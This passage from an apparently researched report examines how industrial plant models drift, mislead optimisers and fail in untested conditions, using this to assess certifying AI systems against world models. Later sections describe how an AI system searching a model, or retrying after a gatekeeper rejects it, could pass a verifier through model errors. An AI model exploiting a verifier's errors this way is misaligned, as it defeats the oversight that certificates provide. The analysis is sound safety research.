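Engineers usually detect mismatch by comparing the model's predictions with what the plant then does. Some error is inevitable because measurements are noisy and unmeasured disturbances affect the plant, but a pattern in the errors can reveal mismatch. If the model is right and the controller allows properly for disturbances, the remaining errors are random, and one error doesn't help predict the next.

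If the errors do show a pattern, a method from Pannocchia and colleagues diagnoses the cause by checking whether the errors depend on the controller's moves. If there is no such dependence, the fault lies in how the controller estimates disturbances, and engineers can correct that using data they already have. If the errors do depend on the moves, the plant model is wrong and engineers must fit a new one, a step called re-identification. In a detailed simulation of a crude oil distillation unit with 14 inputs and 25 outputs, correcting the disturbance estimates reduced a combined measure of poor control by 36 per cent, while fitting a new model reduced it by 80 per cent.

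Even the new model failed the test for randomness by a wide margin, because it was linear and the simulated unit was not. A rule that cancelled a certificate at any sign of mismatch would therefore cancel every certificate based on such a model. A workable rule would have to specify how much error is acceptable, and for which predictions.

Fitting a new model generally requires new experiments, because a well-controlled plant produces uninformative data. In the earlier example, the plant's output is y = 2u. Once the controller has brought the output to 6, the logs contain only u = 3 and y = 6. The model y = 2u fits them exactly, but so do y = 1.5u + 1.5 and y = u + 3. To find out which is right, someone has to move the input to, say, 3.2 and see whether the output goes to 6.4, 6.3 or 6.2. Production managers dislike these tests because they move the product away from its target.

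Noise makes the tests longer. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2. To separate a rise of 0.4 from a rise of 0.3 by two standard errors, engineers must average about 32 readings at each of the two settings. If the column needs an hour to settle for each reading, testing one input takes 64 hours. Doubling the size of the moves would cut the number of readings to a quarter, but would disturb the product twice as much. Kano and Ogawa report that a test can take two weeks on a real unit with many inputs.

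Newer software runs the tests while MPC stays on and keeps the plant within its limits. Forbes and colleagues describe one such test on a Saudi Aramco catalytic reformer, a unit that makes high-octane components for petrol. The software moved seven inputs at once in small steps, and the test took about four days, much less than the original test. Engineers still had to choose which stretches of data to use and check that the new models made physical sense. Forbes and colleagues advise engineers to find out what changed in the process before they install a new model, because otherwise they will struggle to support it later. Commercial software could also estimate how uncertain each model was, but the controllers of the time made no explicit use of those estimates, which a safety proof would need.

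Autoprofit, a project part-funded by the European Union, tried to automate the whole cycle. The companies ABB, Boliden and Sasol worked on it with four universities. Annergren, Kauven and colleagues, in *On The Way To Autonomous Model Predictive Control*, set out the procedure:

- The software calculates how often the plant breaks its limits and how far it runs from its best operating point. If the result is worse than an agreed threshold, diagnosis begins.
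- It adds a small test signal to the inputs and fits a rough model. Because the test is short, many slightly different models fit the data.
- It works out what fraction of those models would give acceptable performance with the existing controller. If the fraction is tiny, it concludes that the plant has changed. Otherwise it assumes that the disturbances have changed, and only retunes the controller.
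- If the plant has changed, it runs a longer test with just enough disturbance that, at a chosen probability, any model still consistent with the data would be good enough for control.

The last step determines how accurate a model must be. Engineers first decide which errors the controller can tolerate, then collect only enough information to rule out the others. A certificate could set its accuracy requirement the same way, based on safety instead of control performance.

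The procedure restored performance on a simulated distillation column with 110 trays. There is less evidence from real plants. In *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control*, de Leeuw reports that test signals hidden from the controller caused no loss of performance at a Boliden zinc plant, and that one of the automatic tuning methods had worked on industrial installations. He thought the results were significant but needed further testing. In *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Performance-Index-Triggered Model Re-Identification*, Lima (2024) was still proposing automatic re-identification as a new framework, with a single stirred reactor as the case study.

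All these tests take place in or near normal operation, so even an up-to-date MPC model may never have been tested under the accident conditions that a safety certificate would have to cover.

### Simulators that the law requires companies to maintain

In the United States, people who want to operate a nuclear reactor take much of their practical examination on a simulator, a copy of the control room connected to a model of the plant. The NRC's notice in the Federal Register (2001) describes how this became compulsory. Before 1987, few plants had their own simulators, and the NRC did not necessarily consider time on a simulator equivalent to time on a plant. That year, it began requiring approved or certified simulators for these examinations, and every licensed power plant eventually obtained one that copied that plant.

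The 2001 rule went further and let applicants use the simulator for five exercises in changing the reactor's power that they had previously done on the real reactor. In return, the model had to match the plant's most recent load of fuel. The current text, in the eCFR's *Simulation facilities*, also requires companies to test a simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies, and let the NRC see the results of any test failures they have not yet corrected. If the NRC finds that a simulator no longer behaves like the plant, the company may not use it for examinations, retraining or the five exercises until it is fixed.

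An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, sets deadlines for updating a plant's simulator. According to a clarification of the 2009 edition by the American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2010), a company has 12 months to review new plant data and decide whether the simulator needs changing. It must make the change within 24 months of the modified equipment entering service. For a new plant or simulator, the first deadlines are 18 and 30 months. The company must also repeat the plant's reactor core tests on the simulator in every fuel cycle and meet the same acceptance criteria. According to the foreword of the 2018 edition from ANS, the 1998 edition introduced tests based on training scenarios, and the 2009 edition added tests after events at the real plant. These events are valuable because they give engineers data on unusual conditions that they could not have created on purpose.

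These rules still allow a simulator to be two years behind its plant. That may be tolerable for training, since an instructor can point out a known difference. But the simulator would be useless for a certificate about the next 24 hours if the outdated part affected the proof.

The NRC used to require companies to send in test reports every four years, which its staff judged to be of minimal value. The 2001 rule dropped the reports, saving an estimated 120 hours per response, but kept the testing and inspections. The total cost of maintaining a simulator is harder to find. In April 2026, the NRC published draft guidance that adopts the 2018 standard (NRC, 2026), but in July the rule still had its 2001 wording.

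When the NRC relaxed the simulator rules in 2001, it cited 14 years of successful experience. That is encouraging about the simulators' accuracy, but it is a regulator's judgement, not a measured error rate. The rule also defines a performance test as a comparison with "actual or predicted" plant behaviour. There is seldom data on actual behaviour in a severe accident, so the test may compare one model with another. The rule is good evidence that companies can keep a detailed model up to date with known changes to a plant when they are required to, but weaker evidence that the model is right about accidents.

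### Was accuracy out of reach, or just not worth the money?

Companies might have neglected their models because keeping them accurate was impossible, or because it wasn't worth the money. If it was impossible, that would count strongly against certifying AI, because spending more would not help. If it wasn't worth the money, the neglect mainly shows how companies behave when a wrong model costs them a little profit.

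Most of the evidence favours the second. Engineers can usually restore a controller by fitting a new model. The 2006 article describes plants that switch a controller off, recommission it later, and within five years often start a project much like the original. They would be unlikely to keep paying for new models if the models never worked. De Leeuw likewise attributes poor upkeep to cost and staff shortages.

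Some neglect is even rational. *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (2020) treats the timing of upkeep as an economic problem, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a controller earns $1 million a year when its model is new, and this income falls by $200,000 a year for each year without recalibration. If engineers recalibrate every T years at a cost of C, and the income falls by k each year, the average yearly loss is

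C/T + kT/2

The first term is the cost of recalibration, and the second is the income lost to drift. The total is smallest when T = √(2C/k). With C at $100,000 and k at $200,000, the best interval is one year. The model then gets steadily worse for a year before anyone corrects it, because recalibrating sooner would cost the owner more than it saved.

If the controller earned less but declined at the same relative rate, the best interval would be longer. If it earned less than about $40,000 a year, recalibration would cost more than it recovered, and the owner should let the controller fail. But if errors were 100 times as harmful as in the original example, because they could injure people, the best interval would fall from a year to about five weeks. We can therefore infer little from a company's maintenance schedule for a profit-making controller about the schedule it could achieve for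 a safety model.

But many companies seem to have neglected upkeep that would have paid for itself. According to the 2006 article, an average MPC project on a crude oil unit costs several hundred thousand dollars and earns it back within a year. Control Global found that project budgets usually leave out recalibration, as though the controller would run without maintenance for the life of the unit, even though the projects would still be very attractive with that cost included. The people who built the controller move to other projects, and managers have little day-to-day evidence of what it earns. The 2006 article ranks such organisational causes above technical ones.

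For AI, the benefit of maintaining a safety model is even harder to see than extra production, because it consists of accidents that don't happen. A developer could let a world model decay even when upkeep was affordable and worthwhile, so a scheme that relied on the developer's own interest would probably fail in some cases. The nuclear simulators suggest that a legal duty with inspections can help.

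It is still unclear, however, whether a plant model can be kept accurate enough for a safety proof. Kano and Ogawa write that MPC can run stably with errors of about 50 per cent in its model's parameters, so restoring a controller doesn't show that engineers could make its model accurate enough for a proof. Size is also an obstacle. A crude oil controller in the 2008 article has 40 inputs and 94 outputs, with 3,760 possible relationships between them, and according to the 2006 article, finding the fault in a large controller can take days or weeks. Companies have rarely tried to keep a whole plant model as accurate as a proof would require, so their record doesn't show whether it could be done with enough money.

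### What an expiry date would involve

An expiry date is easiest to set when drift is slow and measurable. Suppose a certificate for the benzene column is valid for any U of at least 650. Engineers measure U at 800 after cleaning the condenser, and in past records it has never fallen by more than 10 a week. The certificate could run for 15 weeks. If the measurement might be 30 too high, the certificate should run for only 12 weeks.

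An expiry date gives no protection against sudden changes, so the certificate would also have to lapse when someone retuned a controller, replaced a valve or brought in a feed outside the permitted range. Staff would have to report every such change. Records alone would miss some of them, as Firth's team found at the Milford Haven refinery, so the operator would also need to compare the model's predictions with measurements continuously and agree in advance how large an error would suspend the certificate.

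Re-validation would mean testing the model against new data not used to fit it, making test moves where ordinary data were uninformative, and running the verifier again. When the proof failed on the updated model, the rules would have to require the system to stop or hand over to something simpler, much as the NRC can bar a simulator from use. A plant can switch off MPC and continue on its basic controllers, but an AI system that many people depended on would be harder to withdraw, and its owner would have a strong motive to ask for an extension.

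Re-validation also has to be quick compared with the drift. Saudi Aramco's four-day test was worthwhile because a reformer changes over months. If an AI system's environment changed materially every week and re-validation took a month, the certificate would be out of date before anyone issued it. The tests would also require actions whose effects the model could not yet predict reliably, taken while the old certificate was in doubt. A plant has trips and relief valves to protect it during such experiments. Before an AI system could experiment in a hospital or a market, someone would have to decide which experiments were acceptable and who would bear the harm if one went wrong.

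## Can a model that fits plant data still lead to bad decisions?

A model can match every current measurement of a plant and still lead to settings that lose money. The measurements show only how the plant behaves at its current settings, so they can't confirm that the model correctly predicts what would happen at others. Regular maintenance of the model doesn't remove this problem, and it gets worse when software searches the model for the action that scores best. Real-time optimisation (RTO) runs such a search every few hours, so it is the best place in a plant to see what goes wrong.

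### The two-step cycle

Engineers call RTO's routine of refitting a model and then optimising it the two-step approach, although a full cycle has four stages:

1. The software waits until the plant is steady, because readings from a plant on the move would mislead a steady-state model.
2. It averages recent readings, typically over an hour, and adjusts parameters such as the condenser's U to minimise the sum of ((measured − predicted)/σ)², where σ is the normal scatter of each instrument.
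3. It fixes those parameters and searches for the settings with the highest predicted profit at current prices, within the limits on purity, pressure and so on.
4. It sends the new set points to MPC, which moves the plant there. The cycle then starts again.

*Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto, 2016) describes this as the most common strategy in commercial packages, and possibly the only one. Waiting for the plant to settle can be a serious restriction, because complex plants may rarely stay steady for long, as *Real-time reconciled simulation as decision support tool for process operation* (Galan, De Prada and colleagues, 2021) notes. A company can narrow the RTO system to a part of the plant that does settle, but this may leave out important variables.

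The more basic weakness lies between stages 2 and 3. Refitting makes the model's predictions match the plant data at the current operating point, but it can leave the model's slopes wrong. The slopes are how much profit would change if each setting changed a little, and the optimiser needs them to find a better operating point.

### A perfect fit at the wrong operating point

Suppose the operators of the benzene column can adjust one setting, the steam flow u, in convenient units. The column's true profit, in thousands of dollars a day, is

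10 − (u − 3)²

so the best steam flow is 3 and the best profit is 10. Nobody at the plant knows this formula. Their model is

10 + θ − (u − 5)²

which has the right shape but puts the peak at 5, perhaps because it overstates how much extra steam improves the product. The software refits θ in every cycle, which moves the whole curve up or down.

The column starts at u = 3 and earns 10. The model matches that profit only when θ is 4. The fitted model predicts a profit of 14 at u = 5, so the software sets u to 5, and the column actually earns 6.

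In the next cycle the software refits θ to −4. The model now predicts a profit of 6 at u = 5, which matches the plant exactly. The model's optimum is also at u = 5, so the software recommends no change, and the column keeps earning 4 less than it did before optimisation.

An engineer could discover the mistake by cutting the steam slightly, because profit would rise. At u = 5 the plant's slope is −4, while the model's is zero. According to *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015), when the model's equations are wrong, the two-step method usually settles where the measured slopes are still not zero.

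The general requirement is model adequacy. As *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) puts it, the optima of the model and the plant must match for at least one set of parameter values. If M is the model's profit and u* is the plant's best setting, and no operating limit gets in the way, it is enough that some θ gives

∂M/∂u = 0 and ∂²M/∂u² < 0 at u = u*

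so that the model also has a peak there. In the example, the model's slope at u = 3 is 4 whatever the value of θ, so no amount of refitting can help. Where limits do matter, the model must also identify which of them the plant should run up against.

Even an adequate model can have the wrong parameter values, because several values can fit readings from a single operating point, like those from a well-controlled plant, equally well. Readings from several operating points would narrow the choice, but Câmara and colleagues note that commercial software doesn't usually combine such data sets.

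Adequacy is also hard to check because its definition refers to the plant's true optimum, which the company bought the software to find. Researchers get around this by simulating the plant as well. In a standard test case, the Williams-Otto reactor, the simulated plant has three reactions and the model only two. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) report in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* that the model fits the concentrations very well after refitting, yet the two-step approach still misses the optimum.

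### Correcting the slope

Modifier adaptation, the method that Marchetti and colleagues review, leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects its slope. If the plant is now at u_k, the software maximises

M(u) + λ(u − u_k), where λ = (plant's slope at u_k) − (model's slope at u_k)

At u = 5 the plant's slope is −4 and the model's is 0, so λ is −4. Ignoring constants, the software now maximises −(u − 5)² − 4(u − 5), which gives u = 3. This single correction takes the column to its true optimum, although the model's own peak is still wrongly at u = 5. The method corrects limits in the same way. For a pressure limit, for example, it adjusts the predicted pressure using the measured error in that prediction and the error in its slope.

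The column reached the optimum in one move only because the model's curve has the same curvature as the plant's. If the model were 10 + θ − c(u − 5)², each cycle would multiply the distance from the optimum by 1 − 1/c. With c at 2, the distance halves each cycle. With c at 0.5, u alternates between 5 and 1 indefinitely unless the software makes only part of each move. Half-moves would take it straight to the optimum at 3. If c is negative, the model's curve has a minimum instead of a maximum, and the method fails.

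Marchetti and colleagues set out the theorem that if modifier adaptation converges, it converges to a point that meets the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum, even if the model's equations are wrong. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will converge, or that the plant will stay within its limits on the way. That is acceptable when only profit is at stake, but a safety certificate would have to cover every move, including the early ones.

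The method also needs the plant's slopes, which no instrument measures directly. Operators can estimate them by changing the settings slightly, one at a time, waiting for the plant to settle and measuring the change in profit. With ten settings and four hours to settle after each change, the tests take 40 hours for each optimisation, and the feed may change in that time. In a plant that already runs near its limits, some of the tests would also exceed them.

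Noise adds further error to the estimated slope. A bigger step reduces the effect of noise, but it also adds error because the profit curve bends appreciably over the step. Suppose each profit reading has a scatter of 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the best profit. If the engineer raises u from 5 to 5.1, the scatter alone causes a typical error of 1.4 in the estimated slope, whose true value is −4. A step of about 0.4 gives the smallest total error, but the typical error is still about 0.5.

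Reusing data from earlier operating points, or measuring only the few directions in which the model is most uncertain, can reduce the number of measurements needed. Even so, Marchetti and colleagues found that most published applications had fewer than five settings. Only five of the applications used real equipment, four in laboratories and one at industrial scale. In the same year, Câmara and colleagues described slope-based methods as virtually absent from industrial practice.

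### Why an optimiser finds the model's errors

The steam example shows a general mechanism. Let P be the true profit and e the model's error, so that the model's profit is P + e. Let û be the setting that the optimiser chooses and u* the one that is really best. The optimiser chose û because the model scores it at least as highly as u*, which means that P(û) + e(û) ≥ P(u*) + e(u*). Rearranged, this gives

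P(u*) − P(û) ≤ e(û) − e(u*)

The left side is the profit lost through a bad choice. If there is any loss, the right side must be positive, so the model must have overstated the profit of the chosen action relative to that of the best one. Errors elsewhere in the model cause no loss. A model with a small average error can still lead to an expensive mistake if its few large errors overstate the profit of bad actions, because an optimiser selects those actions.

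In the first cycle of the example, the model overstated the profit at u = 5 by 8. The refitted model is exact at u = 5 but understates the profit at u = 3 by 8. The column no longer operates at u = 3, so nobody collects the reading that would reveal the new error.

Random errors alone can make the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose 100 settings would all earn the same, and the model's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overstate the earnings of the best-looking setting by about 2.5. With ten settings the figure is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. So the more settings we search with the same model, the further the chosen one will fall short of its prediction on average.

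Model errors can also lead an optimiser to break the plant's limits. The most profitable operating point often lies at a limit, such as the highest pressure allowed. If the model understates the pressure there by 5 per cent, the optimiser will choose settings that put the predicted pressure at the limit, and the real pressure will exceed it. People who choose settings by judgement usually leave some margin, so the same error might never have mattered to them.

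### RTO in working refineries

Câmara and colleagues studied two commercial RTO packages on crude oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. Their detailed results come from one package, which had a model of about 100,000 equations and ran 1,000 times in three months. The refitting step converged in 59.7 per cent of runs, so about 400 runs produced no updated model.

The earlier stages also had problems. The eight signals examined almost never passed the test for steadiness without a user-set tolerance, and almost always passed with one. The software also estimated 11 parameters describing the crude oil. The refinery changed its crude about once a week, but many of these estimates moved by as much as 20 per cent between consecutive runs, roughly an hour and a half apart. The oil can't have changed that much, so the parameters were probably absorbing errors from elsewhere, as U did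 when air leaked into the condenser.

The researchers then looked at profit in two ways. The first was the gain that the software predicted each time it chose new settings. This was always positive, as expected, because an optimiser that finds nothing better can leave the settings alone, but the median was only 0.01 per cent. The second compared the profit predicted by one run with the profit the model calculated at the start of the next. The median difference was negative, so the plant usually fell short of the prediction.

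Both figures come from the RTO model, not from measured profit, so they can't show whether the refinery made or lost money. A plant that falls short of its predicted gain may still have gained something, and the feed or the weather may have changed between runs. But we should expect a shortfall when an optimiser selects among options whose real differences are smaller than the model's errors, and a predicted gain of 0.01 per cent is very small. Câmara and colleagues concluded that many of the changes added useless variability to the plant's settings.

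Other companies report much better results. In *Digital Transformation and Expanding Capabilities of Industrial Process Control and Optimization*, McConnell, Georgis and colleagues describe RTO at ExxonMobil, where software sends set points directly to the controllers. One application covers the cracking furnaces, refrigeration and separation units of an olefins plant. A conference abstract, *Real-Time Optimization*, reports that the company has used RTO for many years and has extended it to whole sites. Neither source gives profit figures. Two Dow researchers do, in INFORMS's *Operations Research and Advanced Analytics at Dow* (2023). They credit a typical system with 1 to 5 per cent more capacity, 1 to 5 per cent lower energy use and an overall improvement of 1 to 2 per cent. In Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*, the engineer Umesh Mathur cites documented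 payback times ranging from less than a month to two years.

These accounts come from companies and practitioners describing their own successes, and failed projects are rarely written up. Still, firms have kept paying for RTO for more than 35 years, so they have probably gained something from it. This is consistent with the theory, because a bad model can still improve on the starting point. If the benzene column had started at u = 6, where it earns 1, the bad model would have moved it to 5, where it earns 6. The owner would have recorded a large improvement without knowing that the column could earn another 4.

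A bad model can also give the right setting when one of the plant's limits determines it. If the reboiler could supply no more than 2 units of steam, the true best setting would be 2, and the model would also give 2. Although the model would be wrong about the peak, it would correctly show that profit rises with steam up to the limit, which is enough to choose the setting. The slopes matter most when the best point lies away from the limits, which is also where RTO can add the most to ordinary MPC.

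Successful users seem to know this. McConnell and colleagues emphasize checking which way the model's outputs move when each setting changes. If that direction differs between the RTO model and the controllers, they send conflicting signals, and the operators lose trust in the software and use it less.

### Learned models and phantom optima

Companies want to replace physical models, which are expensive to build, with models learned from plant data. A learned model can get slopes wrong in far more ways. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) measured how much harm this can do, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. They had written the simulation, so they knew its true optimum, and repeated searches found only one.

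Dake and colleagues trained two main types of model. The hybrid models kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the reaction rates, while the black-box models used a neural network for the whole reactor. The training data covered the full range of settings that the optimiser could choose, so the models never had to extrapolate. On data held back from training, the typical error was about 2 per cent for the hybrid models and 5 per cent for the black-box models. The team trained 20 copies of each type from different random starting points, and the copies made almost identical predictions.

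Dake and colleagues then optimised the models and tried the recommended settings on the simulated plant. The worst hybrid result lost just over 30 per cent of the available profit, and the worst black-box result lost more than 50 per cent. The models had several peaks where the plant had one, and the researchers call the extra peaks phantom optima.

Their control experiments suggest that the data were not the problem. When the researchers fitted equations of the correct form, with nine parameters, they needed only a tiny fraction of the data to bring the loss down to 1.3 per cent, even with noisy measurements. Neural networks trained directly on the reaction rates also found the true optimum, but those rates can't usually be measured in a real plant. When the researchers continued training these networks on concentrations, as they would have to with a real plant, the networks drifted away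 from the right answer while still fitting the data well.

The losses look large partly because profit was only 7.4 per cent of revenue. A loss of 30 per cent of profit is about 2 per cent of revenue, which is close to the model's typical error. Many businesses have thin margins, which is a reason to expect the same problem elsewhere, but the same models might work well for decisions with wider margins. The plant was also a simplified simulation, and Dow, which funded the work, uses physical models for its own real-time optimisation.

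The 20 copies agreed closely in their predictions but still led to bad decisions. This matters for AI safety because developers often train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the models are unreliable. An engineer could have got a better warning by optimising the settings with each copy and comparing the recommendations, which varied widely. Even that test can miss errors, because models that share a wrong assumption can all recommend the same wrong setting.

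In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) had more success with a neural network. Their simulated unit separates methane from carbon dioxide by capturing the carbon dioxide with a solid. With the unit undisturbed, they optimised five objectives in turn. Every result stayed within its limits, and the network's predictions were off by at most 1.7 percentage points. After the feed changed, methane purity fell from 92.3 to 76.9 per cent. They retrained the network on 43 new samples, and the next optimisation raised purity to 90.3 per cent, which met the specification.

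In a harder test, the solid gradually lost capacity. Retraining on samples from the whole range of remaining capacities led the optimiser to settings that broke a limit, but retraining on samples taken at the final capacity kept purity above 92.4 per cent once the unit had settled. So optimising a learned model can work, but safe operation here depended on choosing between two sets of training data that both looked reasonable.

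Both studies used conventional search algorithms, so they are indirect evidence about AI agents. But an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulator carries out a similar search. Training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone or knowing that the simulator has errors. The inequality above holds for any search method, provided that the chosen action scores at least as well in the model as the truly best action.

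### When a certified AI system would be searching its model

Certificates have a similar weakness. If an optimizer has already searched the world model for profitable actions that pass the verifier, a disproportionate number of the actions it finds will pass because of errors in the model.

Suppose a plan would really take the column to 1.8 bar, above the limit of 1.5 bar, and the model's pressure predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The chance that the model predicts a pressure under the limit is about one in 740. That might be acceptable for a single plan that somebody proposed for reasons unrelated to the model's prediction. But if an AI system can try 1,000 such plans, each with its own independent error, the chance that at least one passes is about 74 per cent. In practice, similar plans would have related errors, which would lower that chance. But a good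 optimiser doesn't try plans at random, and it may need far fewer attempts.

Whether this applies to a certified AI system depends on how its developers use the world model. It clearly applies if the system plans by searching the model, or if the developers trained it in the same model that the verifier uses. It also applies if they train one controller after another and keep the first that passes. Even without a copy of the model, an agent under ARIA's original plan would in effect be searching the gatekeeper's model if it could see which of its proposals the gatekeeper rejected and try again. Developers could cause the same problem by revising the world model until the proof succeeds, since a proof can succeed because the model leaves out a danger.

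Searching for a proof is different, because once the controller, the model and the specification are fixed, no amount of effort can produce a valid proof of a statement that is false in the model. An AI system can therefore search for a barrier function for as long as it likes without making the certificate less reliable. The risk is also much smaller if engineers designed the controller without the world model, say by tuning it on the real column, and then checked it against the model once. The model may still be wrong, but the controller was not selected to exploit its errors. No search could exploit a model that was sound in the strict sense of level 4, though it is difficult to build one that is also precise enough to permit useful actions.

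For everything in between, the verifier should report how many candidates the developers tried before one passed, much as a medical researcher should disclose how many hypotheses they tested. Developers could also hold back another world model, built by different people from different data, and use it only for the final check. This would catch the errors that the two models don't share. But they would have to keep it out of training, and also limit how often they use it, because the developers, and possibly the AI system, would learn a little more from each rejection about what passes the final check.

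## How do plant models perform in untested conditions?

Plant models tend to be much less reliable in conditions that nobody has measured. The best evidence comes from new kinds of plant, which engineers must design before they have anything to compare the model with. The RAND Corporation studied 43 plants, most of them novel in some way, and found that output fell further short of the design when less of the calculation was based on data from earlier plants. Familiar plants also enter untested conditions during start-ups and faults. At Three Mile Island, the operators had trained on a simulator that couldn't reproduce the accident they faced.

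### RAND's study of new plants

In the late 1970s, the American government was preparing to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Cost estimates for such plants kept rising, and most of the few that companies had built ran badly. The Department of Energy paid RAND, a research institute, to find out why. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) reported the results.

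There were too few fuel plants for a statistical study, so the researchers used 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. Thirty-four companies supplied about 400 facts about each plant. The companies chose which plants to submit, but RAND asked for plants with some new technology and told companies not to pick one solely because it had missed its targets.

Performance here means average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity. Early problems should be over by then, and planners generally assumed output of 85 to 95 per cent. Of the 43 plants with production data, 22 fell short of 85 per cent, and ten produced half their capacity or less. Nine plants had no new process steps, meaning steps that used equipment, chemistry or a physical process nobody had used commercially before. Those nine averaged 94 per cent, while the rest averaged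 66 per cent.

The researchers also asked about each plant's heat and mass balances. These are equations like the one for a tray in the benzene column, and engineers use them to size the vessels, pumps and heat exchangers. To solve them, engineers need to know, for example, how much of the feed will react and what impurities will form. If an earlier commercial plant has the same step, they can use its data. Otherwise they calculate the figures from theory.

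The percentage of balance equations based on data from earlier plants was the best single predictor of output, with a correlation of +0.76. The number of new steps was second, at −0.67. Plant size (+0.09) and year of completion (+0.02) were barely correlated with output.

Merrow and colleagues then looked for the combination of measures that best accounted for output, and arrived at

output = 85.77 − 9.69N + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

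where N is the number of new steps and B is the percentage of balances based on plant data. W is a score from 0 to 5 for how much difficulty the engineers had with waste handling during development. S is 1 if the plant mainly processes or produces solids, and 0 otherwise. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in output (R² = 0.90), and its typical error is about 9 percentage points.

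For a plant that processes liquids and has two new steps and a waste score of 2, the equation without the balance term gives 85.77 − 19.38 − 8.24, or about 58. The predicted output is 88 per cent of capacity if 90 per cent of the balances are based on plant data, but 68 per cent if only 30 per cent are. With the same number of new steps, the plant would comfortably meet its owner's expectations in the first case and miss them badly in the second.

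The number of new steps in a plant was not significantly correlated with its number of measured balances, though we might expect more new steps to mean fewer measured balances. Merrow and colleagues suspected that the position of the new step explained this. If only the last of ten steps is new, data from earlier plants can cover nearly all the balances. If only the first is new, nobody knows exactly what will flow into the second, and that uncertainty carries through the other nine steps even though they are familiar.

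Solids plants performed worst, averaging 49 per cent of capacity, compared with 84 per cent for liquid and gas plants. Plant data supported only 26 per cent of the balances for solids plants, compared with 69 per cent for liquid and gas plants. According to the regression, this difference in data accounts for about 14 points of the 35-point gap in output.

### How much the correlation proves

We should expect the equation to fit new plants less well than its R² of 0.90 suggests, because the researchers chose its four measures and tested the fit on the same 43 plants. They report correlations for 26 measures. By a rough calculation, the best four of 26 random measures would "explain" about a third of the variation among 43 plants, so luck is very unlikely to account for the whole result. Merrow and colleagues warn that using the equation for prediction is risky, especially for plants unlike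 the average one in their sample.

The cause of the low output is also hard to identify. A plant with 90 per cent of its balances measured is close to a copy of an existing plant, so its owner probably also has proven equipment and experienced staff. Another plant may produce little because a pump keeps breaking, even if the engineers calculated every flow correctly. We therefore can't read the 0.33 as the gain from replacing a theoretical figure with a measured one. Hindsight may also have affected the data, because companies supplied it after their plants had been running. Engineers who had struggled with a plant may have been more likely to remember its design as guesswork.

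Another limitation is that the study measured production, not safety, and a plant that makes half its intended output may still be safe. The findings are evidence about how well engineers can predict the behaviour of a new plant. A certificate would also require such predictions, but about a much smaller set of outcomes.

The companies seem to have been slow to learn from these shortfalls. Merrow and colleagues found no change in expectations about performance over the roughly 12 years their sample covered. Some companies kept no central records, and many blamed each failure on peculiar circumstances that wouldn't recur. They were often right about the specific problem, but the next new plant would have a different unforeseen problem, and the companies could have planned for that.

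### Later evidence

Edward Merrow, who led the RAND study, later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that collects data on industrial projects. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on just under 1,300 projects with some innovation. The general pattern is the same as in the RAND study, but here the effect of new steps depends heavily on what the plant processes. Each new step is associated with a loss of 2.6 per cent of output for liquids and gases, and nearly 8 per cent for uniform solids. With three new steps, plants that process uniform solids average 65 per cent of planned output in months 7 to 12. Plants that process mixed solids, such as raw ore or municipal waste, average less than half.

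RAND's estimate was 9.7 points per step for all materials, so the penalty for liquids and gases looks much smaller in the later data. Differences in the mix of projects and the statistical controls may explain part of the change. Even so, the 1981 equation would probably underestimate how well a new liquids plant would perform today.

The larger database also revealed an effect that RAND had missed. About half the innovative projects had no new steps and only connected established steps in a new way. In RAND's 43 plants, counting such connections did not improve the prediction. In the IPA data, each one is associated with a loss of 4.7 per cent of capacity, after allowing for any new steps. Merrow writes that project teams often don't regard these connections as innovation, and so examine them less carefully. A developer who connects two well-tested AI systems could easily make the same mistake.

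Theory can sometimes support a very large increase in scale. Merrow mentions one successful process that went straight from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, but it had only two new steps and processed only liquids and gases. Merrow finds simulators most useful when the materials are uniform and fully known, and less useful for solids and mixtures of solids, liquids and gases.

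A plastics recycling project shows how a test on simulated material can miss problems with the real material. The chemistry worked very well on the bench with a simulated feed, so the developers began a commercial plant without building a pilot plant. Partway through, they discovered that used plastic contains cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process couldn't handle one of the contaminants, and the company had to stop and build a pilot plant.

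Engineers sometimes try to compensate for missing data with generous safety margins. On one large biofuels project, the team added a second reactor after seeing fouling in the bench reactor, and added more catalyst because it expected unknown contaminants to deactivate it. Well into the detailed design, the engineers concluded that they couldn't make the heat and mass balances add up, and they paused the project indefinitely. A margin helps only if the engineers know which quantity is uncertain and roughly how large the error could be.

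Margins also tend to be too small. Each new step is associated with a cost overrun of 3.1 per cent, but companies add only about 0.3 per cent to the contingency in their budgets. Merrow blames the politics of budgeting, since teams seem to understand the risk. Someone seeking a certificate for an AI system would face similar pressure to state a small uncertainty.

Pilot plants help, but they are experiments and can fail. According to Merrow, pilot plants that included every step failed to provide essential data 30 per cent of the time, and smaller units that tested only some steps failed to do so 60 per cent of the time. RAND counted a technology as proven only once a company had used it commercially, however well it had worked in a pilot plant. By the same standard, success in a sandbox would not prove how an AI system behaves in the outside world.

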